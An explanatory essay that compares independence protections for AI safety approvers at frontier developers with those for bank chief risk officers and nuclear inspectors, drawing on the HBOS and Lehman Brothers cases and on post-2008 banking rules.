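# Independence protections for AI safety officers, compared with bank risk officers and nuclear inspectors

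## What makes a safety approver independent

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these companies have a safety approver, a person or small group inside the company whose approval it requires, or formally seeks, before it trains or deploys a model. For example, the version of Anthropic's safety policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined makes one officer responsible for approving relevant training and deployment decisions.

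Sooner or later, a safety approver has to tell the chief executive that a profitable launch should wait. The chief executive is usually the person who sets her pay, approves her headcount and can dismiss her. The incentives also favor launching, because the money lost to a delay can be counted within a week, while nobody can prove that the delay prevented an accident, even if she is right.

### Four protections

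Four protections are meant to make it safe for a safety approver to say no: a reporting line to the board, protection from dismissal, pay that does not depend on launches, and a secure budget. Each protects against a different pressure, and having one does little to make up for the lack of another.

An officer has a reporting line to the board when she can present her findings to the directors herself, without the chief executive summarising them first. This guards against executives filtering the information. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them, and the executives may tell them what the directors want to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives hold the information.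 Access to the board matters because the board can replace the chief executive. However, a reporting line does not make the directors able to understand a technical evaluation or willing to act on one.

Protection from dismissal means that the executive whose launches the officer judges cannot remove her alone, for instance because the board must consent. This protection is worth little unless it also covers demotion, reorganisation and non-renewal of her contract, since any of these would end her influence just as well. An officer who expects to lose her job over an objection may never raise it, so there may be no threat for anyone to find afterwards. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing any overseer by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". The paper also calls for protecting the junior staff who first raise problems and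 keeping their names out of the published record of a decision. That matters for the officer too, because she can only weigh what the engineers are willing to tell her.

Pay that does not depend on launches removes personal gain from the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that neither the pay nor the promotion of the person who challenges a decision should depend on its going through. Shares are harder to deal with than bonuses, because an officer who owns stock in her employer gains when a launch raises the company's value, even if her contract doesn't mention launches. This gives her a reason to approve a launch even if nobody pressures her.

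A secure budget covers staff, computing power and time. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities takes scarce specialists and many of the same processors that the research teams want. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists expertise, authority, the practical capacity to act, and information complete enough to reveal a problem as what a reviewer needs, though it is discussing regulators. An underfunded officer who is willing to report problems may not be able to find them. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA's rule that a separate team, with its own managers and budget, must check software on which astronauts' lives depend.

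Suppose the head of model safety at a mid-sized developer reports to a committee of the board. Only the full board can remove her, and she draws a fixed salary and owns no shares. Her team, however, borrows its processors from the research division. Three weeks before a launch, she wants to test whether the new model can break into a company network unaided. The full test would take 500 processors for ten days. The head of research is behind schedule and lends her 50 for a weekend, enough for two per cent of the work. Her team finds nothing alarming in that portion. She truthfully tells the committee that she has no evidence of danger, the minutes record that an independent officer raised no objection, and the launch goes ahead. Nobody threatened her or offered her anything, but she couldn't run the full test because the research division controlled the processors.

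(She could have refused to approve until the test was complete. Whether "I have not finished looking" counts as grounds for a no depends on what her approval is worth, which is a separate matter from her independence.)

### Independence and authority

A safety approver is independent if she can make judgments without being punished for them. Independence is different from authority, which is the power to make those judgments binding. An officer with a secure post is independent, but she can only advise if the chief executive may ignore her reports. An officer who can block a launch by withholding her signature, but will lose her job if she does, has authority she will seldom use.

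Rosenbacke and colleagues say control requires identifiable people who can prevent or interrupt an action while doing so still changes the outcome. Warning, auditing, publishing a report and recommending a halt all fall short of this. They also do not think the ability to request a delay answers the question in their title.

An approver's authority depends on details that are easy to overlook in a policy document. One is which decisions reach her. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a release is the last of what may be hundreds of choices, so an officer who sees only the release may arrive after the important ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Another is what happens by default. Delay and missing evidence work against her if a launch may proceed unless she objects, but against the people who want to launch if they need her approval. If approval had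 been required, the head of research in the example would probably have found the processors. It also matters who can overrule her and whether that is recorded. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the company record, before it acts, whether it accepted, overrode or ignored her challenge, and who overrode it.

### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is the freedom an officer has on paper, under the charter, her contract and company policy, while actual independence is the freedom she has in practice. Outsiders can check formal independence by reading those documents, but they usually can't observe actual independence until the officer's judgment conflicts with the company's interests.

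Internal auditors are in theory independent of senior management, but Schuett writes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them and that staying independent is a continual struggle. Rosenbacke and colleagues give a more general explanation from institutional theory, in which organisations adopt structures that make them look legitimate and then carry on much as before, so a committee can exist for years without influencing anything.

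Conversely, an officer with no written protection may speak freely because the company could not withstand the scandal of losing her. Her successor will not inherit that freedom, because it depends on her and not on the position.

As evidence of actual independence, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to publish how many decisions they recorded and how many of those were challenged, changed after a challenge, or stopped. They also want any power to stop a launch exercised or tested under independent observation, because they consider an untested power only a claim. They are rightly wary of counting vetoes. Many vetoes might mean a vigilant officer or careless work upstream, and none might mean a cowed officer or a company that fixes problems before she needs to object. They put more weight on the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. This seems the better measure, but a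 company could pad it with trivial changes, so someone would have to read the cases behind the number.

### The three lines model

Most large companies divide risk management according to the three lines model. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, and who are responsible for the risks it creates. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or security, who help the first line and also monitor and challenge it. In a bank, the chief risk officer (CRO) heads the second-line function that covers the risks the business takes. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board and assesses the work of the other two. According to Schuett, the CRO tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells the board how far to trust the CRO's account.

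Nobody is sure where the three lines model came from. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) dates its first explicit mention to about 2003 and its surge in popularity to the years after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors across 166 countries, three quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body behind the standard version, revised it in 2020 and replaced its position paper again on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure remains.

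The popularity of the three lines of defence model is weak evidence that it works. Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none, only studies of internal audit by itself. He also lists long-standing criticisms of the model. The second line is often too close to the people who earn the profits and adopts their appetite for risk. It may lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show. When several people are responsible for a risk, each can assume that another is managing it. Schuett still thinks AI companies should adopt the model, though he describes the case for it as plausible rather than proven.

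A safety approver fits the second line best, since she checks launches that other people want. But she also decides whether to approve them, which makes her position harder to classify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found it unclear whether Anthropic's officer is a first-line decision-maker or an independent second line. The IIA's 2020 guide to the scheme, *The Three Lines Model*, treats risk specialists who set limits and make decisions as part of management, because they are "in the kitchen making sausages". Under the same guide, a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board gains "a degree of independence" but remains within management.

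A safety approver cannot be independent in the same way as an auditor. Auditors answer to the board, have free access to people and data, and take no part in management's decisions. An approver needs explicit protection for her access and her right to report to the board. But if her approval is binding, she takes part in management's decisions, so someone else has to check her work. In public information up to 2024, Schuett found no sign that the frontier developers had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee.

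### Employees and outside inspectors

Unlike any of these people, a government inspector does not depend on the company she inspects for her job or bonus, but the company can limit what she sees. She therefore first needs guaranteed access to staff, records and unfinished work, much of which an employee gets through daily work. Schuett notes that outside auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to share sensitive research with them, and that an audit typically covers a single point in time. An inspector who relies on the company for information and expertise may also come to share its views. Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

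An inspector also needs protection from her own agency and the politicians above it. The agency sets her pay and decides whether to act on her findings, and the politicians control its budget. The four protections still apply to her, but her employer is a government agency rather than a company.

The source of authority also differs. A bank supervisor acts under law, and Rosenbacke and colleagues describe powers that escalate from asking a question to issuing a warning, giving an order and withdrawing a licence. If a safety approver's power comes only from company policy, the company can remove it by changing the policy.

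Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside an AI developer, fall between insiders and outsiders. The developer does not employ them, but if it pays for their work, it can stop paying when it dislikes their conclusions. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that several developers pay into a common fund under an independent body. Insiders are still needed. Schuett treats outside checks as a complement to internal ones, because managers can capture their own staff.

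An approver who is an employee is usually compared with a bank's chief risk officer, because regulators wrote detailed rules for that role after the 2008 financial crisis. Writers with a broader interest in how risk builds up also compare AI with banking. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that frontier AI poses a problem at least structurally similar to the one financial regulators faced after the crisis, and that their designs can be borrowed for AI governance if they are translated explicitly.

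The best-known outside safety official is nuclear power's resident inspector, a government employee stationed full time at one plant. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because of the scale of the possible disaster, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Much of the wider literature comparing AI with nuclear technology is about weapons and treaties. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four problem areas, only one of which is domestic safety regulation. The critics she cites object that AI is a general-purpose technology that is hard to detect and changes quickly. She responds that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, since it can show that a successful nuclear policy would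 fail for AI.

The most important difference for an AI safety approver is that the evidence is weaker. A bank's risk officer can usually point to years of loss data, and a nuclear inspector can point to the design that the regulator licensed. Methods for assessing the risks of frontier models seemed to Schuett much less sophisticated than those in nuclear power or aviation. An approver will often have to reject a launch based on results that a competent colleague could see as grounds for approval, and a chief executive who wants the launch will easily find such a colleague.

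## HBOS and Lehman Brothers: risk officers removed before the 2008 crisis

The British bank HBOS and the American bank Lehman Brothers both collapsed in the autumn of 2008. Each had earlier removed a senior risk officer who had argued for more caution. Official investigators later examined both banks' records, so the cases are unusually well documented, but the motives for both removals are still disputed.

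### Paul Moore at HBOS

HBOS was formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland. It did ordinary banking rather than complicated trading, and it grew fast. On 1 October 2008 it had to ask the Bank of England for emergency funding, and Lloyds TSB later took it over. The main official account is *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). These regulators succeeded the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks when HBOS failed.

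HBOS used a federal version of the three lines model. The risk team in each division reported to the head of that division, and a central department called Group Risk was supposed to challenge them all. In early 2004 the FSA doubted that Group Risk could do this, and it raised the bank's capital requirement from 9.0 to 9.5 per cent and had the accountants PwC examine the bank's risk management. PwC found that the arrangements generally worked well. In November 2004 HBOS told its head of regulatory risk to leave. The next month the FSA lifted the extra capital requirement, citing its confidence in the calibre of Group Risk and the internal auditors.

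That was Paul Moore, a barrister and former KPMG partner, who oversaw the bank's compliance with FSA rules and reported to the chief financial officer, Mike Ellis. Moore says he held the post from 2002 to 2005, while the FCA and PRA say he held it in 2004. His account comes mainly from a memorandum he sent to the House of Commons Treasury Committee in 2009, which van Deventer (2009) reprinted in *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure*.

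Moore writes that his department examined the sales culture at HBOS and concluded that it had got out of control. He told the board to consider how fast sales could grow without putting customers and staff at risk, but the company secretary left the remark out of the minutes. When Moore queried this, Ellis replied that the minutes were not a verbatim record. Later somebody left the full version of a critical report out of the audit committee's papers. Moore circulated it himself, and Ellis complained that it looked as though they were making an issue of it. The committee's chairman thanked Moore and said he now understood how serious the problems were.

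Moore could therefore reach the directors, but he suffered for it each time. He once suggested to the audit committee that someone in his position should report directly to a non-executive director, in case he ever had to criticise the executives. He says Ellis strongly reprimanded him for the suggestion. Regulators wrote this reporting line into their rules for large banks only after the crisis.

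On 25 October 2004 Ellis told the FSA in confidence that HBOS planned to appoint Jo Dawson to a new post of group risk director, with Moore reporting to her. On 8 November the bank told Moore he was redundant. According to Moore, chief executive James Crosby wrote that the decision was "mine and mine alone" and said that Moore had lost the confidence of key executives and non-executives.

The BBC reported that, according to HBOS, Moore lost his post in a restructuring and his replacement was a banker with 20 years' experience who reported directly to the chief executive. This formally raised the status of the post, since Moore had reported to the finance chief. But the restructuring cannot fully explain his removal, because two weeks earlier the new structure had included a job for him.

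Dawson was not a risk specialist. She had been responsible for advisory sales, which she would now have to oversee, and the FSA raised this conflict of interest with Crosby. He answered that she had to succeed in the role so that she could use it as "a launch pad for a more senior role". He also told the FSA, through the company secretary, that it should not second-guess his choice. The FCA and PRA take the launch-pad remark as a sign that HBOS saw the post as a step in an executive's development. If so, the group risk director's next promotion would depend on the executives whose plans she was supposed to challenge.

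Moore took his complaint to the FSA on 20 December 2004. He alleged that HBOS had dismissed him for doing his job well, that Dawson was unfit for her role, and that the retail division resisted challenge. The FSA, which had to approve Dawson's appointment, withheld approval while KPMG investigated for the bank's audit committee. KPMG spent about 80 hours interviewing 28 people. It reported on 28 April 2005 that it had found no evidence that Moore was dismissed for doing his job too well. It considered his poor relationships with senior colleagues a key factor in the decision, and nothing it had reviewed suggested that Dawson was unfit. The FSA had approved her after hearing the preliminary findings in March.

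KPMG was a poor choice of investigator because it was the bank's own auditor, Moore was a former partner, and one of the two KPMG partners on the review had worked in the same team as Moore. The FCA and PRA called the appointment inappropriate even by the standards of the time, but they also thought the review looked comprehensive. Moore told them that he had not objected to KPMG at the outset. He complained in his memorandum that KPMG had failed to interview key witnesses, while Crosby complained to KPMG that it had interviewed "far too many people for far too long".

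Even a better investigator would have had trouble with the evidence. Moore's job was to tell colleagues that they were breaking rules, which could have damaged his relationships with them whether he did it clumsily or well. KPMG gave weight to consistent criticism from senior executives and non-executive directors. It told the FSA that the non-executives were so outspoken that the case against Moore was largely incontestable. Yet Moore quotes the chairman of the audit committee praising his department in November 2004, the month Moore lost his job. Moore also told the FSA that he got on well with every division except retail. If that is true, it counts against the idea that he was simply hard to work with, but the FSA had only his word for it.

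HBOS settled Moore's claim for unfair dismissal in mid-2005, on terms that barred him from speaking about it. He spoke anyway in February 2009, when the Treasury Committee was questioning the former heads of the failed banks. Risk.net's *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations* (2009) reported that Crosby then resigned from the FSA's board. (The FCA and PRA later found no evidence that he had improperly influenced the supervision of HBOS.) Moore then made a 53-page submission claiming, according to Property Week, that Andy Hornby, Crosby's successor as chief executive, had received a specific warning four years earlier.

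In a statement on 12 February, the Financial Services Authority (2009) maintained that it and KPMG had investigated Moore's allegations properly. It added that its concerns about risk management at HBOS long predated his. But it also said that KPMG had examined Dawson's fitness for the post, not the bank's wider risk controls, so KPMG's report did not settle whether Moore's warnings about the bank were right.

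Another senior specialist, Angela Smith, left Group Risk during 2005. She was in charge of financial and operational risk, and that March she told the FSA that senior management cared little about improving risk management in the business lines. She said the board had deliberately left her function short of resources. The FSA noted that she might be somewhat bitter, because she had been a candidate for Dawson's job, but its supervisors had doubts of their own. In September they told Dawson that a key test was whether Group Risk could "get the divisions to stop doing things". Dawson's successor, Dan Watkins, impressed both the FSA and the audit committee's chairman. A third director had taken over by April 2008, and in July the supervisors concluded that Group Risk had so far been weak in dealing with the corporate lending division.

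Much of the damage came from corporate lending. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of peers and MPs, estimated in its April 2013 report on HBOS that the combined losses of the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made the bank insolvent (UK Parliament, *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management and the Board"*, 2013). Moore's dispute had been with the retail division, which was not one of those three, and his job was compliance with FSA rules rather than the quality of corporate loans. It is therefore doubtful that keeping him would have saved HBOS.

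His view of the bank's culture has held up better. He says he told the board that HBOS was growing too fast for its controls, and the FCA and PRA also concluded that its strategy put growth ahead of risk. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK: Banking Standards Commission publishes report on the failure of HBOS* (2013) quotes the Commission's description of the board as "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose".

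Moore had neither a secure reporting line nor protection from dismissal. On reporting lines, City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports that he told the Commission that executives responsible for growth may not act properly on a risk officer's concerns if those concerns get in the way of growth. Crosby removed him on his own authority, and KPMG found that HBOS had no defined procedure for making anyone of Moore's rank redundant. But a rule requiring the board's consent might not have helped, given what the non-executives told KPMG. If Smith was right about resources, Group Risk also lacked a secure budget.

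### Madelyn Antoncic at Lehman Brothers

After Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, an independent examiner had to establish what had gone wrong. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) drew on interviews with more than 250 people and about 34 million pages of documents. One of Valukas's tasks was to determine whether anyone had grounds to sue Lehman's managers or directors, so he judged their treatment of risk by a legal standard.

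In 2006 Lehman changed its strategy from what some of its officers called the "moving" business to the "storage" business. Until then it had mostly bought assets such as mortgages to package and resell. Now it began to keep more of what it bought, especially commercial property, loans for corporate takeovers and private equity stakes. These could earn more but would be hard to sell in a downturn.

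The main check on this strategy was the risk appetite limit, which was meant to cap how much the firm could lose in a year while still making an acceptable profit. Staff calculated daily how much of the limit the firm's positions used. If the total exceeded the limit, a committee of the top executives, the chief financial officer and the chief risk officer had to decide what to do.

In late 2006, when Lehman was setting the limit for the next financial year, its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, argued for raising it from $2.3 billion to $2.6 or $2.7 billion, an increase of up to 17 per cent. The limit was raised by 43 per cent, to $3.3 billion, apparently as a compromise with other senior managers. Lehman also changed how it calculated the limit. Under the old method, the new figure would have been several hundred million dollars lower.

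Lehman used up the higher limit within months. In May 2007 it committed to buying into Archstone, a large property company, and its share included a $2.3 billion equity position it hoped to resell. Lehman left that position out of the daily calculation until August. Including it would have shown immediately that the firm was over its limit. After staff included Archstone, Lehman stayed over the limit for several more months and then raised it again. It raised the limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4.0 billion.

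Lehman also eventually exceeded its concentration limits, which were supposed to keep it from putting too much into one line of business, by 70 per cent in commercial property and 100 per cent in takeover loans. Its regular stress tests, which estimated losses in a crisis, left out property and private equity because these had been small when the tests began, and Lehman didn't revise the tests as those holdings grew. In 2008 staff ran an experimental test that included them, but senior management never saw the result. It estimated losses of $13.4 billion, of which $10.9 billion came from positions that the regular tests left out.

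Lehman meanwhile used its risk controls to reassure outsiders. In July 2007, while Archstone was still missing from the calculation, Lehman's risk staff met officials from its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One of the staff described the risk appetite limit as a true, hard limit. According to the SEC's notes, Antoncic, the chief risk officer, then came in and "gave virtually the same speech". The notes don't show whether she knew that Archstone had been left out. Valukas found that Lehman's management treated the limit as a soft guideline.

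The evidence about Antoncic's removal is thinner. Valukas cites press reports that in 2007 Lehman removed both her and Michael Gelband, the head of its fixed income division, because they opposed the build-up of risky assets that would be hard to sell. He gives these reports as part of the reason for his investigation but does not adopt their explanation. Antoncic's interview with Valukas and e-mails from November 2006 support the account of the argument over the limit. But she was still representing Lehman to the SEC eight months later, so that argument alone probably did not lead to her removal. If the press reports about Gelband were right, running a division that brought in revenue did not protect him either.

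Valukas found that Lehman's management regularly disregarded or overruled the firm's risk controls, but he concluded that no claims over risk management were worth bringing against the officers or directors. The law of Delaware, where Lehman was incorporated, protects business decisions unless they are reckless or irrational, and management could lawfully exceed the firm's internal risk limits. Two weeks before the bankruptcy, a Lehman employee complained in an e-mail that risk management "lacked sufficient authority within the Firm".

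Direct access to the board might have let the risk officer give directors a fuller picture. Executives told the directors that Lehman was deliberately taking more risk and had exceeded its firm-wide risk limit, but they left out some details of how far and for how long, and did not explain the gaps in the stress tests. The directors generally told Valukas that they would have liked to hear more about such problems if they were serious and lasting, but would not necessarily have acted on what they heard.

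Antoncic had advantages that Moore lacked, including a seat on the committee that dealt with breaches of the limit and a large staff that worked only on risk. If the press reports are right, she lacked protection against dismissal. But even with a secure post, she could only have kept arguing, because her colleagues could raise or exceed the limit without her agreement.

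## The chief risk officer rules written after 2008

Before the financial crisis, a bank could largely decide how much standing its chief risk officer (CRO) had. Regulators have since written rules on whom the officer reports to, who can remove her, what her pay may depend on and what resources she needs. Five sets of rules matter most for large banks in the United States and Europe, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

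The most complete set of rules comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors from many countries agree on common standards. Its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced guidance from 2010. The current text, *Corporate governance* (2026), is one chapter of a consolidated set of guidelines published on 1 January 2026. It is only guidance, which each country applies "as the national authorities see fit", so a bank has to follow only the parts its own regulator adopts.

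The United States has two sets of rules. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks, and its Regulation YY is binding. The section on risk officers, *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (12 CFR 252.33), applies to holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks themselves. The OCC (2014) set "heightened standards" for banks with at least $50 billion in assets, issuing them as guidelines under a law that lets it enforce them. The OCC must demand a corrective plan from a bank that breaks a regulation made under that law, but it can choose whether to demand one from a bank that falls short of a guideline. If the bank doesn't produce an acceptable plan or carry it out, the OCC can issue a public order and enforce it in court or with fines.

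Article 76(5) of the European Union's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive covers the head of risk management. A directive binds the member states, which then pass laws that bind the banks. The United Kingdom wrote these provisions into its own rules while it was a member. In 2016 it added the Senior Managers Regime, under which regulators approve the people in a bank's top posts and can penalise them individually.

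### Reporting to the board

Under the Basel guidelines, the CRO reports directly to the board or its risk committee, and she should be able to approach either at any time. She should also be able to meet them without executive directors present. Paul Moore had asked HBOS for something similar, without success. The guidelines also discourage "dual hatting", or giving the CRO a second executive job such as finance chief, because she would then have to check her own work.

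Regulation YY requires the CRO to report to both the risk committee and the chief executive. Reporting to the chief executive keeps her close to the company's plans, but it also means she has to judge her own boss's plans. The regulation is more demanding about the committee. Its chair must be an independent director who has not worked for the company in the past three years, and at least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The committee must meet at least quarterly, review the CRO's reports and keep full records, including of its risk-management decisions. These requirements address a weakness of any reporting line, that the directors may not understand what the officer tells them. Requiring only one experienced member is a weak safeguard, though, particularly if the others defer to the chief executive.

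The OCC's standards place the chief risk executive one level below the chief executive and give her unrestricted access to the board. The EU directive requires that the head of risk be able to go directly to the board's supervisory side, independently of senior management, "where necessary", but it doesn't specify who decides when that is. An officer who has to justify bypassing the chief executive is in a weaker position than one who meets the directors every quarter.

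### Protection from dismissal

The Basel guidelines call for the board or its risk committee to approve the CRO's appointment, dismissal and any other change to the position, which would include a demotion. If the bank removes the CRO, it should announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor, but it doesn't have to make the reasons public.

These guidelines make it harder to remove a chief risk officer quietly, since the chief executive has to persuade the directors and the bank has to explain the decision to its supervisor. A determined board can still remove the officer, and the guidelines give the supervisor no power to reverse the decision.

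EU law is stricter in form than the Basel text. A bank may not remove its head of risk without prior approval from the management body in its supervisory function, meaning the directors who oversee the executives. A bank that violates the national law implementing this requirement breaks banking rules, whereas a bank that doesn't follow the Basel text only departs from good practice. But the EU provision doesn't clearly cover a reorganisation that takes away the officer's influence without removing her from the post.

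The British regime adds two safeguards. A named director, normally the non-executive who chairs the risk committee, is personally responsible for safeguarding the risk function's independence. Regulators must also approve a new CRO before she starts, which makes it harder for a chief executive to install a more pliable successor. Approval is a limited safeguard, since the FSA approved Jo Dawson at HBOS under an earlier system despite its doubts.

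The two American sets of rules differ most on dismissal of the chief risk officer (CRO). The OCC's standards require the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment and removal of the chief risk executive. Section 252.33 of Regulation YY requires a holding company to appoint a CRO with suitable experience, but it has no clause on dismissal, so it does not stop the chief executive from dismissing the CRO if the company's own rules allow it. The section also sets no deadline for filling a vacancy, a gap that became important at Silicon Valley Bank.

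### Pay

All these rules are meant to separate the risk officer's pay from the business she checks. Under the Basel guidelines, a bank should set the pay of its control staff independently of any business line they oversee, and should judge their performance mainly by their own objectives. The board approves the CRO's pay. Regulation YY requires only that her pay and other incentives be "consistent with providing an objective assessment" of the company's risks, so the company has to work out what that means and persuade its examiners.

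EU law is more detailed. Article 92 of the directive requires banks to pay control staff for meeting the objectives of their own functions, regardless of how the business areas they control perform. The board's remuneration committee directly oversees the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes banking standards, add that the pay of control staff should be mostly fixed.

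However, the directive still leaves the risk officer with a stake in the bank's success. Article 94 generally requires banks to pay at least half of any bonus for their most influential staff, including the head of risk, in shares or similar instruments, and to defer at least 40 per cent of it for at least four years. If the head of risk has a salary of €400,000 and a bonus of €200,000, at least €100,000 of the bonus must come in shares or similar instruments, and at least €80,000 of it must be deferred.

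Regulators designed these requirements with traders and chief executives in mind. A trader who receives his whole bonus in cash in January has no financial reason to care whether his position fails in March. Deferral gives him one, and so do the provisions in the Basel guidelines that let a bank cancel or recover pay after losses or misconduct. The same rules have a mixed effect on a risk officer. Deferred shares give her a reason to worry about a loan that could sink the bank in three years, but she also gains whenever growth she might have questioned lifts the share price. Fixed pay would remove both incentives.

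The United States has no equally detailed pay rule. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to write rules on incentive pay at financial firms. The agencies proposed rules in 2011 and 2016, and some of them did so again in 2024, but none had become final by the end of that year.

### Budget

The rules on budgets are the least detailed. Under the Basel guidelines, the board or risk committee should review and approve the CRO's budget, and there should be enough staff who know the markets and products they check. EU law requires the risk function to have sufficient resources but does not specify who decides what is sufficient. Section 252.33 has no clause on the CRO's budget, although it requires processes to ensure that the risk function is independent.

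Even the Basel version mainly protects the total budget. A board that approves a budget will usually start from a figure prepared by management, and the directors may never hear what the officer asked for. Annual approval also does little to help an officer who needs a particular dataset this week from an unwilling department. The guidelines address this separately by stating that the CRO must have access to all necessary information. At HBOS, Angela Smith's complaint about resources reached the regulator. Under the Basel text, she would at least have had grounds to take it to the directors who approved the budget.

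### Warnings without a veto

Most of these rules protect the chief risk officer's freedom to object but do not give her the power to block decisions. Regulation YY makes her responsible for overseeing risk limits, reporting deficiencies and resolving them in good time, but gives her no right to block a transaction. Article 76(5) of the EU directive involves the risk function in all material risk management decisions and lets it warn the directors, who can hear the warning and still proceed without breaching the article.

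The closest thing to a launch rule in the Basel guidelines concerns new products. A bank should delay a new product, service or major transaction until it has adequate processes for managing the risks. The risk function contributes its assessment, but the guidelines don't give the CRO the final decision on whether the processes are adequate. When a bank decides to exceed its risk limits, the risk function should report the exception to the board and monitor the position. A reporting rule like this would have helped Lehman's directors see how far the firm had exceeded its limits, though it would not have required them to reduce the risk.

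A footnote to the guidelines discusses the veto. Some CROs sit on the committee that approves large loans. This gives them early information, but an officer who has voted for a loan is in an awkward position if she later has to criticise it. Some banks therefore prefer to let the CRO veto loans without asking her to approve them, so a loan that goes ahead is not her decision in the same way.

A chief risk officer who has only a veto has to use it before the loan goes ahead, even if she is still waiting for information. A bank could solve this by forbidding the loan until she has had the information and time to decide, but the footnote doesn't cover this.

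The European Banking Authority's 2021 guidelines on internal governance also let each bank decide whether to give its head of risk a veto. Under the guidelines, the head of risk should be able to challenge decisions, and the bank should document the grounds for her objections. A bank that gives her a veto over decisions made below board level should define its scope and explain how others can appeal. The board therefore makes the final decision. That makes sense in a bank, where someone has to weigh a loan's risk against its returns, but it means the head of risk's influence ultimately depends on the directors.

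British regulators can also penalise a senior manager, such as the chief risk officer, who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area. This gives her a personal reason to object in writing and to keep evidence that she did, but it might make her more concerned with defending herself than with stopping the breach.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have been narrowing their rules. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed to raise the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. This would reduce the number of covered organisations from 31 to five, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*, or the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). (One organisation can own several banks, which may explain the difference.) The OCC also asked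 whether to remove or adjust some of the responsibilities that the standards give to independent risk management. It took comments until 2 March 2026.

The OCC argues that the benefits of such prescriptive standards may justify their burdens only at the largest and most complex banks. It would keep the power to apply them to a smaller bank whose operations are complex or unusually risky. According to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*, the agency still expects banks released from the guidelines to maintain robust risk management, and the Federal Reserve's standards may continue to cover them.

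Those standards would replace only part of what the banks lose. Suppose a $300 billion national bank belongs to a holding company of about the same size. Today the OCC's standards require the board's consent to remove the bank's chief risk executive. If the OCC adopts the proposal and makes no exception for this bank, Regulation YY will still require the holding company to have a CRO who reports to the risk committee, but its section 252.33 won't require the board's consent to dismiss the CRO. The bank could keep that protection voluntarily, and many banks probably would.

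A second change is already final. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises banks, limited when their examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank must correct. Examiners must generally point to an actual violation of law or to an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision*. They can still record a weakness in the bank's policies as an observation, but the bank does not have to act on it.

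Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* notes that the definition of financial harm covers every component of the standard bank rating except management. A poorly protected risk officer is a management weakness, so an examiner would have to link that lack of protection to probable losses. Supporters of the rule argue that supervision had come to rely too much on paperwork and subjective judgment, and that examiners should base their demands on objective facts. But the harm from a weak risk officer may be hard to link to losses until they occur. The OCC still has its separate power to enforce the heightened standards against the banks they cover.

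The Federal Reserve may also raise its thresholds. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, its head of supervision, announced on 6 October that the board would consider raising fixed-dollar thresholds to account for inflation and economic growth, then adjusting them every five years. The Federal Reserve was still considering the five-year adjustments on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). If it applied them to the $100 billion threshold in Regulation YY, section 252.33 could stop covering some holding companies near that threshold.

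The EU has moved in the opposite direction with *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024), usually called CRD6. It gave member states until 10 January 2026 to change their laws, with most changes applying from the next day and some later. Clifford Chance's *CRD6* (2024) lists new suitability requirements for "key function holders" and written statements of what each is responsible for. The heads of risk, compliance and internal audit are key function holders unless they sit on the management body, according to Lawplayer's copy of the directive. The directive also extends penalties to key function holders, and supervisors can no longer let one person serve as both chair and chief executive.

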